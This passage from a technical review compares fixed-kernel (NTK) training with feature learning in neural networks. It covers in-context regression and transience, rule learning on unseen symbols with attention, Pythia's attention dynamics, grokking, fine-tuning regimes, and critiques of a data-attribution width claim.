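A Gaussian has no skewness or excess kurtosis, and its mean and covariance determine all its higher moments. Turnbull and Simon proved that replacing the pool in f_mem with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression, using that mean and covariance. A memorising model therefore differs mainly in its use of the higher-order statistics of a finite pool. The rest of the difference comes from the pool's mean and covariance, which approach those of the original Gaussian as T grows.

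Cutting off f_mem at degree three is a rougher approximation, because the matrix inverse in f_gen contains higher powers of the inputs. With ordinary Gaussian inputs, the cubic part captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the generalising solution, which is 54% for L = 7 and d = 5, and 96% for L = 96 and d = 3.

### Three phases of kernel learning

In Turnbull and Simon's main example, d = 5, L = 7 and T = 16, so each prompt is a vector of 47 numbers. With few training prompts, the kernel's predictions use the mean of the 16 tasks and don't depend on the examples in the prompt. With more prompts, the kernel learns the cubic term and begins to infer tasks outside the pool, with an error close to that of the generalising solution. At this noise level, even the ideal predictor shrinks a new task vector by a third on average, so its predictions are imperfect too. In the last phase, higher-degree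 terms pull the inferred task towards the nearest of the 16 training tasks. The error on pool tasks falls throughout, while the error on new tasks falls and then rises.

The experiments with this kernel stop at 50,000 prompts, before the kernel memorises the pool. The rest of the curve, up to 10¹² prompts, is a theoretical prediction. Turnbull and Simon made the task easier in two ways. They used a hand-built kernel that is linear in the query and omits many irrelevant polynomials, so it is not fully rotation-invariant. They also adjusted the inputs in each prompt so that XXᵀ was exactly a multiple of the identity, which makes the generalising solution cubic. But they also tested an ordinary Gaussian kernel on unadjusted inputs, with up to about 25,600 prompts and pools of 1 to 256 tasks, and its errors agreed well with the theory.

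To observe the last phase, they trained the output weights of a network with 8,192 fixed random features, with d = 4, L = 5 and T = 8. The network's error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution between 10⁵ and 10⁶ prompts and began to rise after about 10⁷.

This rise and fall of in-context learning is called transience. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports it in transformers trained on the same regression task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that it occurs at moderate task diversity, while models trained on few tasks memorise immediately and models trained on many often keep generalising. Most earlier explanations assumed that separate circuits for generalising and memorising compete during training. A network with fixed features cannot form such circuits but still shows transience,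 so transience alone is not evidence for them.

A few tasks can be enough for generalisation. In three dimensions, Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per prompt, a random-feature network began to learn the cubic term after about a million prompts, and once it had learned the term, it inferred new tasks almost perfectly. After nearly a billion prompts, it had not started to memorise the four tasks.

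Turnbull and Simon also varied the pool size at d = 8, with randomly drawn tasks. With up to four tasks in the pool, random-feature networks did about as badly on new tasks as the memorising solution. They then improved as the pool grew to about 64 tasks. But Turnbull and Simon stopped these runs once the networks had learned the cubic term, long before memorisation. The experiment therefore reproduces the benefit of more tasks, but not the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found.

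### Delaying memorisation in a transformer

The theory also predicts when a model that can learn features will memorise. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers with Adam on pools of 256 tasks, with d = 8 and 16 examples per prompt. Every pool had zero mean and identity covariance, but the pools differed in their higher-order statistics. Pairing each task β with −β removed skewness, and optimising the tasks then reduced their kurtosis. The table gives the overall size of each statistic.

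| Pool | Skewness | Kurtosis | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| random draws | 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | generalises, then memorises |
| paired, lower kurtosis | 0 | 2.39 | generalises for longer |
| paired, kurtosis removed | 0 | at most 0.002 | still generalising after 300,000 steps |

Comparing the two paired pools is cleaner than a comparison with the random pool, which also has skewness. Besides controlling kurtosis, the optimisation pushed the sixth-order statistics of both paired pools towards Gaussian values. The results show that the shape of the task distribution can delay memorisation at a fixed task count, but they do not establish that the transformer trained with a fixed kernel, since a network that learns features may also pick up simple statistics first.

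Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the tasks are, not on how many there are. But the number of tasks limits how Gaussian a pool can be. In eight dimensions, a polynomial of degree at most two has 45 coefficients, so for any pool of fewer than 45 tasks, some nonzero polynomial of this kind is zero at every task. Its square averages zero over the pool but has a positive average under a Gaussian, so the pool cannot match all of a Gaussian's moments up to fourth order.

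The theory also implies that a kernel will eventually memorise any finite pool, unless the pool matches a Gaussian at every order that matters. In smaller transformers trained on more than 1,024 tasks, Raventós and colleagues saw predictions still moving towards the generalising solution after two million steps. Those models might memorise the pool much later, or not at all.

### What the kernel pays for its generality

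Turnbull and Simon acknowledge that feature learning lets a model learn in context more efficiently. They estimate that a rotation-invariant kernel needs about L²d²/2 prompts to learn the cubic term, because it must first account for about that many quadratic terms that don't contribute to the answer. For L = 200 and d = 100, this is about 200 million prompts.

A generic kernel is inefficient here partly because it ignores the structure of the prompt. Fitting linear attention is also regression on fixed features, as in the previous section, but it uses only d² features however long the prompt is (10,000 at d = 100). A model can therefore be far more efficient than a generic kernel without learning any features.

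The results cover linear functions and Gaussian inputs in at most eight dimensions. The theory uses an approximation of the kernel's eigenfunctions that has no general proof. The nonlinear tasks of the previous section need a separate analysis.

### Rules for unseen symbols

Boix-Adserà and colleagues study a task in which the architecture makes an even larger difference. A *template* is a string that can contain ordinary symbols and wildcards. To generate an example, one replaces each wildcard with a symbol, using different symbols for different wildcards and none that already appear in the template. The label depends only on the template. For instance, with the templates

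αα → +1 and αβ → −1,

the training data might include AA and BB with label +1, and AB and BA with label −1. A model that has learned the rule should give CC the label +1 and CD the label −1, even if C and D never appeared in training. Other templates describe short programs, where the answer depends on how variables are used but not on their names.

A fully connected network cannot learn this rule from the standard input, which gives every symbol its own coordinate at each position. The weights attached to C and D contain no information from the training examples. Their initial values are random and follow the same distribution, so replacing one unseen symbol with another at either position does not change the network's expected output, which is therefore the same on CC as on CD. If this output is a, the expected squared errors on the two strings are at least (a − 1)² and (a + 1)². One of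 these is at least 1, which is the error of predicting zero.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that training fails in this way on templates made only of wildcards, even though weights that solve the task exist. The result holds for any amount of data, for both SGD and Adam, and whether or not the network learns features.

### How random attention recognises a repetition

The transformer in the positive result has one attention layer followed by a nonlinear layer. Training changes only the final output weights. The embeddings, the query, key, value and output matrices of attention, and the nonlinear layer keep their random initial values. As the numbers of heads and dimensions go to infinity, training becomes ridge regression with a random-feature kernel. This kernel is narrower than the transformer's full NTK, which also includes gradients with respect to the internal weights.

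The kernel can detect repetition because two copies of the same symbol receive correlated attention scores. In the simplest version, without position signals, the scores of the two symbols in AA are equal, while those in AB are independent. Each string is followed by an end marker, where the head's output is read. With standard Gaussian scores, the marker gets on average 38% of the attention after AA and 33% after AB. These averages do not depend on which symbols the strings contain.

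The table compares the resulting attention kernel with that of a fully connected network for pairs of strings whose only common symbol is the end marker.

| Pair of strings | Attention kernel | Fully connected kernel |
|---|---|---|
| AA and BB | 0.17 | κ |
| AA and BC | 0.16 | κ |
| AB and CD | 0.14 | κ |

The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on how many positions agree, so it has the same value κ in every row and cannot distinguish the templates. The attention kernel does distinguish them, but only slightly. If we treat its three values as inner products between two template vectors, the cosine between those vectors is about 0.998. A predictor has to amplify the small difference between them, which helps explain why this simple rule takes so much data to learn.

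The general proof uses the matrix N of kernel values between fresh examples of each pair of templates. A new string has nearly the same kernel values with most training examples as any training string from its template. If N is invertible, ridge regression can use this similarity to predict approximately the average label of that template.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that N is invertible for any finite set of templates that never match the same string, for almost all settings of the kernel's parameters. The proof uses a cosine activation, though they expect most non-polynomial activations to work. With n training examples, the prediction error is at most

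C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C/√ρ,

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a wildcard of a template. If two wildcards draw uniformly from 1,000 symbols, each symbol appears with probability 2/1,000 and ρ is 500. The constants c and C depend on the templates, and the theorem gives no values for them. More examples alone do not make the bound small, because training also has to use many different symbols.

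*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) extends this analysis to classification with the logistic loss, again training only the last layer. It shows that whether training succeeds depends on which examples happen to share symbols as well as on ρ. In the same/different task with 100 symbols, two "same" examples share a symbol with probability 1%, a "same" and a "different" example with probability 2%, and two "different" examples with probability about 4%. Two training sets can have the same ρ but different overlaps, and the predictor may generalise from only one of them.

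### Making repetitions easier to see

Based on the proof, Boix-Adserà and colleagues added a trainable multiple of the identity, aI, to each head's combined query-key matrix. This raises the attention score between copies of the same symbol, so the model does not have to detect repetition through small differences in random attention. In experiments that trained the whole transformer, the change cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. Some heads in the pretrained language model GPT-2 also have strong diagonals in these matrices, similar to what Fu and colleagues saw in BERT.

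Outputting an unseen symbol is harder than classifying a string that contains one. For the task of copying a single symbol, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, as the embedding dimension goes to infinity, the loss on unseen symbols does not fall at the start of training. It does fall if another trainable multiple of the identity, bI, is added to the combined value-output matrix. The theorem covers only the start of training, but in experiments larger embeddings also made copying worse, and adding bI corrected this. With both changes, which add 288 parameters to GPT-2's 117 million, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 16.83 to 16.40 (lower is better).

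*To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that these changes have problems when a task has several unseen variables. It attributes the problems to unseen tokens' embeddings collapsing during training, and proposes methods to prevent the collapse.

### A kernel with the same architecture

Training the internal weights still helps. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a finite transformer to distinguish αβα from αββ. This model learned to handle unseen symbols, but it needed more examples and more passes through the data than a fully trained transformer. Larger initial attention weights reduced the difficulty. The researchers do not explain why full training does better.

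Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, measured a similar gain for fully connected networks. They represent each symbol by a fixed random vector with d coordinates, so new symbols share coordinates with old ones and the impossibility result above does not apply. A two-layer network then has to decide whether two vectors z and z′ are equal. It can do this with four ReLU neurons that compute

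|s·(z + z′)| − ρ|s·(z − z′)|,

where s is a fixed direction and ρ is now a positive constant. For equal vectors the second term is zero, so the output is positive. For different vectors it is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, which is 94% at ρ = 10.

In the rich regime, where the network learns features, training produced hidden weights of this form, and the network generalised after training on few symbols, regardless of d. In the lazy regime, where the kernel stays fixed, the same architecture could also learn the rule, but the number of training symbols it needed grew with d, at worst as d².

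These comparisons measure the effect of feature learning because the architecture stays the same. Comparing a trained transformer with a fully connected network's kernel would be misleading on template tasks, because the transformer's own random features already distinguish strings that the fully connected network's kernel treats as identical. Crediting the transformer's success to learned features requires showing that its own kernel fails or needs more data.

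## Trained transformers: measured departures from a fixed kernel

The theorems so far derive a training regime from assumptions about width, scale or data. In a transformer that someone has actually trained, one can measure how far training departed from a fixed kernel. Researchers use three kinds of measurement:

- **The kernel.** They compute the NTK on the same inputs at two checkpoints and take the cosine between the two matrices, ⟨K_s, K_t⟩ / (‖K_s‖ ‖K_t‖). A value of 1 means that the kernel has kept its shape. The NTK of a particular finite network is its *empirical NTK*.
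- **The outputs.** They train the linearised model from the same starting weights and measure how far its predictions lie from the network's.
- **The hidden representation.** They track the activations themselves, for instance how easily a linear classifier can separate them.

These measures can give different results. In the two-weight network of the first section, the weights moved a long way but the kernel kept the same shape.

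The empirical NTK also takes a lot of memory to compute. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that storing the gradients of a model with 100 million weights, for 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, would take 40,000 gigabytes. Researchers studying large language models therefore often measure something easier to compute.

### Attention in Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from very early in training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) uses these checkpoints to track the average attention of each head in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. For every pair of frequent tokens, it averages the attention weight from one to the other when both occur in a text. The paper calls the resulting table a kernel,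 but unlike the NTK, it contains attention weights rather than gradients, so it does not determine how a training step changes the outputs.

This table barely changed up to step 128. The similarity between successive checkpoints stayed at 1.0 while the loss fell by more than three nats. The attention pattern then reorganised quickly, changing fastest just before steps 1,000 to 2,000, when Pythia's induction heads form, and settled afterwards. A head's attention varied across tokens by a factor of only about 1.5 at initialisation, as random weights would produce, and by a factor of more than 20 by the end.

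An average can hide behaviour that depends on context, so Adler and colleagues also replaced the output of every head with a prediction that uses these averages and ignores word order. Until about step 100, this changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. After that, the increase in loss grew sharply. They made the replacement only at positions holding one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about 65% of the text, but extending it to 80% gave the same result.

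So early training changes the embeddings, values and feed-forward layers but leaves attention almost unchanged. Smaller models, such as the one for Han and Ghoshdastidar's occurrence task, train in the same order. This does not show that the early phase is lazy, because the embeddings may be learning features while attention barely changes. The steep fall in loss does not show feature learning either, because early predictions of language models resemble plain word frequencies, which a linear model can learn.

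The reorganisation began after the same number of tokens in all three models. Adler and colleagues take this as a sign that the amount of data sets the timing, not the size of the model. But all three models were trained on the same number of tokens per step, so the number of weight updates would explain the timing equally well.

### Grokking as a change of regime

Grokking seems to offer a cleaner test, because it separates fitting the training data from generalising. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed that a grokking network first fits its data in the lazy regime and generalises later, when it enters the rich regime. Work from 2026 gives this account a mechanism but also challenges it.

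Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what could drive learning after the network has classified every training example correctly. They study bias-free ReLU networks with squared loss and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. With one hidden layer and a fixed kernel, weight decay leaves a fraction

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

of each target component unfitted, where λ is the suitably normalised weight decay and Λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component. At λ = 0.01, the network misses 2% of a component with Λ = 1 and half of one with Λ = 0.02. The remaining error is largest where the current features are weakest.

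This error then changes the kernel. For one component of size y, their simplified equation is

dΛ/dt = 2λ (ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ),

where a is the strength with which the error feeds back into the kernel. If a is positive, the kernel grows in the direction the task needs. The whole right-hand side is multiplied by λ, so at weak decay the delay in training steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the ordinary weight decay. Halving either one doubles the delay. That a is positive is an assumption, consistent with the experiments but not proved.

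Pracher and colleagues directly measured the NTK of a network learning addition modulo 97. The kernel's periodic structure, which matches the task, kept sharpening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had saturated for much of that time. They also trained 7,560 such networks and 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23, and the delay followed 1/(ηλ) in both groups.

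This timing is weak evidence of feature learning in the transformers. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models, whose features cannot change, also grok when trained with weight decay, with the same dependence on ηλ.

Kumar and colleagues varied laziness by multiplying the output by α and dividing the learning rate by α². This correction works for squared loss and plain gradient descent, where the gradient grows as α². *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that it is misleading with AdamW, a version of Adam common in transformer training. AdamW divides out the size of the gradient, so α hardly affects the initial step size. Dividing the learning rate by α² then makes training at α = 10 a hundred times slower. It also weakens the weight decay by the same factor, because standard implementations multiply the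 decay by the learning rate.

In the one-layer transformers, a larger α delayed generalisation under the usual learning-rate correction, but led to earlier generalisation when the learning rate was held fixed. The delay could therefore come from slower training and weaker weight decay rather than from laziness.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how much features improve before grokking begins. They trained multilayer networks and, where applicable, transformers on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. They tracked the critical dimension, which falls as the manifold capacity described in the first section rises, so a lower value means a better representation. Depending on the task and model, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise.

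This rules out a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay frozen until grokking begins. It is compatible with the theory of Pracher and colleagues, in which the kernel grows smoothly and accuracy jumps once many test examples cross their decision boundaries. The percentages also include change from when the network was still fitting its training data. Singh and colleagues also saw the final-layer features of their transformers change throughout training.

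Interventions give a more direct view of what the delay depends on:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Normalise the inputs to the feed-forward layer | Fastest generalisation of the variants tried |
| Normalise only the inputs to queries and keys | No generalisation within 10,000 epochs |
| Reset two of eight attention heads during training | Generalisation still occurs |
| Train a new decoder on a frozen, trained encoder | Generalises from few training integers |
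| Train a new decoder on a frozen, random encoder | Fails with few training integers, succeeds with many |

Singh and colleagues ran the two normalisation experiments. Normalising removes differences in the length of the activations, which the feed-forward layer otherwise uses to memorise. Normalising queries and keys also stops the model from adjusting how sharply it attends. Both experiments changed the delay a great deal, though neither was designed to change the training regime.

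The head resets come from *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), which compared ten random seeds per condition. At a weight decay of 0.05, resetting the two heads lowered the peak of σ_H, the diagnostic the paper monitors, by 0.055, a large effect (1.19 standard deviations of the paired differences). At a weight decay of 0.015, the peak fell by 0.021 (0.61 standard deviations), which was not statistically significant. The network could evidently do without what those heads had learned by then, but the experiment does not measure the NTK.

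The encoder experiment comes closest to testing whether learned features matter. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) used one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and sends an odd number n to 3n + 1. Its result agrees with the sample-size separations in earlier sections, in that learned features reduce the amount of data needed and plentiful data can substitute for them. However, the decoder still trains, so the model with a random encoder is not a fixed-feature predictor of the whole task.

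*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) also supports the lazy account. Preconditioning speeds up learning along the kernel's slow directions, and it shortened the grokking delay on MNIST when large initial weights had induced grokking. But Chou and colleagues found that an MNIST example of grokking induced this way is unusual. During its long delay, the representation got worse, and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on it fell. Training with ordinary initial weights and more data removed both the delay and the decline.

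### When fine-tuning stays nearly linear

In fine-tuning, the fixed kernel is computed at the pretrained weights instead of at a random initialization, so it can contain features learned during pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore be lazy even though the model as a whole depends on feature learning. Malladi and colleagues (2023) analysed fine-tuning as kernel training in this sense.

The criterion of Chizat and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, since a small starting error favours lazy training. A pretrained model that already answers nearly correctly starts with little error, while a model with a new random output layer may start with much more.

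According to Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, what happens in between depends on how the network was set up before pretraining. They study diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own small network like the two-weight example. Each coordinate's coefficient β is the difference between two products, each of a hidden weight and an output weight. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they reset the output weights to a chosen size γ and rebalance the hidden weights so that the network's output starts at zero.

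They proved that fine-tuning by gradient flow picks, among all coefficients that fit the new data, those with the lowest total cost. The cost of each coefficient depends on a number

s = 2c(1 + r)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²,

where b is the coefficient that pretraining learned and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The relative scale r runs from −1, when the hidden weights start at zero, to 1, when the output weights do. If β is well below s, the cost is about β²/(2s), a quadratic penalty like that of kernel regression. If β is well above s, the cost is nearly proportional to β, which favours solutions that use few features.

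The table evaluates their formula at c = 0.01 for a feature that pretraining used (b = 1) and one that it did not (b = 0). The last column shows the factor by which the penalty on the used feature grows when β doubles from 1 to 2. A factor of 4 corresponds to lazy training, and a factor near 2 to rich training.

| r | γ | Cost of β = 1, used feature | Cost of β = 1, unused feature | Growth when β doubles |
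|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 4.0 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 2.1 |
| −0.99 | 0 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 2.3 |

With r = 1, fine-tuning is nearly linear and strongly biased toward pretrained features. Large output weights (γ = 10) also keep it linear but make pretraining almost irrelevant. At r = −1, the network learns features from scratch. In the last row, the hidden layer starts pretraining with much smaller weights than the output layer, and the network reuses pretrained features but also keeps learning features. Anguita and colleagues found this best for new tasks that need only some of the pretrained features.

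They report that the same scales affect fine-tuning in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The exact formula applies to the diagonal network, so it predicts the direction of such effects better than where a large language model lies between the regimes.

### Finding features in the trained kernel

If training changes the NTK to suit the task, the final kernel should reflect the learned features. An eigenvector of the empirical NTK assigns a number to each example in a dataset, so one can check whether these numbers follow a known property of the examples. Lin tested this on networks trained to add a and b modulo 29. After grokking, such networks compute with sines and cosines of a, b and a + b.

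In a network with one hidden layer, the kernel had two distinct groups of 56 strong eigenvectors. The first group contained almost all of the 28-dimensional space of waves in a, with an overlap of 27.5 out of 28. The second contained the waves in a + b, with an overlap of 26.5. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8.

Only the second group is evidence of learning, because the first already matched the waves in a and b before training. The second group's overlap rose smoothly from a low value and increased fastest around the start of grokking. This agrees with the gradual change in representations that Chou and colleagues saw.

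In a one-layer transformer, which uses only a few frequencies, the leading eigenvectors of individual layers overlapped with the relevant waves by about 3.9 out of 4. Lin reports that in the language model Gemma-3-270M, the leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features better than the same number of principal components of the activations. The method uses the kernel only after training, so the kernel doesn't have to stay fixed during training.

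### Data attribution and the claim of 10²⁴ neurons

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Retraining without each example in turn would take too much compute, so methods such as TRAK linearise the model and calculate the effect of removing an example. If the linearisation is poor, the scores may be wrong.

Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, argue that this undermines such methods for transformers. They claim that even simplified attention would need more than 10²⁴ neurons on MNIST, and 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10, to train as a kernel method. This would contrast sharply with the theorems that give sufficient widths for softmax transformers to train this way.

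Their attention layer has no trained weights. It takes the matrix X, whose n rows are all the training images, and computes

XXᵀX.

Each image attends to the whole training set, whereas in a transformer, tokens attend to tokens within the same input. After rescaling, the results go into a two-layer ReLU network with trained hidden weights. The model is therefore an ordinary ReLU network on preprocessed images, and Minoza and colleagues show that its NTK converges as the width grows.

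The claim is about how fast it converges. Let G = XXᵀ be the matrix of inner products between images, and κ the ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue. The preprocessing replaces G with G³, which raises this ratio to κ³. By the theorem, a small kernel error then requires a width of at least order κ⁶ n log n. For MNIST, κ is about 1,200 and n is 60,000, so the required width is at least on the order of 2 × 10²⁴.

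The proof in the appendix establishes something else. It shows that the difference between the finite and infinite kernels at initialisation is *at most* of order

λ₁³ √(n log n / m),

where m is the width and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G. It then asks how large m must be for this bound to fall below a fraction of the infinite kernel's smallest eigenvalue, for which it uses another one-sided estimate. A width that makes an upper bound small is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, one would need a lower bound on the error, and the proof contains none.

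The same reasoning would exclude networks that Minoza and colleagues describe as converging. For the ReLU network without attention, it gives a width of order κ² n log n, which also appears in one of their remarks. On MNIST that is about 10¹² neurons, yet they treat this network's behaviour at widths up to 4,096 as ordinary convergence.

Even if correct, a lower bound of this kind would show only that the starting kernel differs from its infinite-width limit. The network could still be in the kernel regime, because a finite network can train lazily with its own starting kernel. Multiplying its output by a large constant would push it towards that regime at any width, as in the analysis of Chizat and colleagues.

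The experiments compare each trained network's predictions with those of its infinite-width kernel:

| Width | MNIST, plain ReLU | MNIST, with attention | CIFAR-10, plain ReLU | CIFAR-10, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45.1 | 10.3 | 246.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,024 | 39.9 | 33.3 | 101.7 | 10.4 |
| 4,096 | 39.2 | 43.4 | 56.9 | 12.6 |

With attention, the distance is larger at width 4,096 than at width 16, although convergence should make it shrink. It is still smaller than the plain network's distance in five of the six comparisons. Training used Adam, which does not follow the NTK equation for gradient descent, so part of the distance may be unrelated to width. When Minoza and colleagues compared the kernel matrices by cosine similarity, the attention model did move closer to its limit as it widened.

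They also measured how easily attribution scores change. They took the 10% of training examples that helped a prediction most, altered the images slightly with an adversarial attack, and counted how many of those examples now appeared to harm the prediction.

| Data | Flip rate, plain ReLU | Flip rate, with attention |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| MNIST, two classes | 8.4% | 41.0% |
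| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 15.5% | 14.0% |

The attention model's scores were much less stable in three of the four cases. Its preprocessing mixes all the training images, so altering some of them can change the features of every other image. That would make scores unstable even if the network trained exactly as a kernel method. The difference nearly disappeared after adversarial training, when the flip rates on ten-class MNIST were 43.4% for the plain network and 42.2% for the attention model.

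These flip rates cannot show whether linearisation fails, because both sets of scores come from kernel regression with the network's empirical NTK. A test would require removing examples, retraining the network and comparing the actual change in its predictions with the calculated one. TRAK also does not require the kernel to stay fixed throughout training. It linearises around the trained weights, so the approximation only has to hold for the change that removing the examples would cause.
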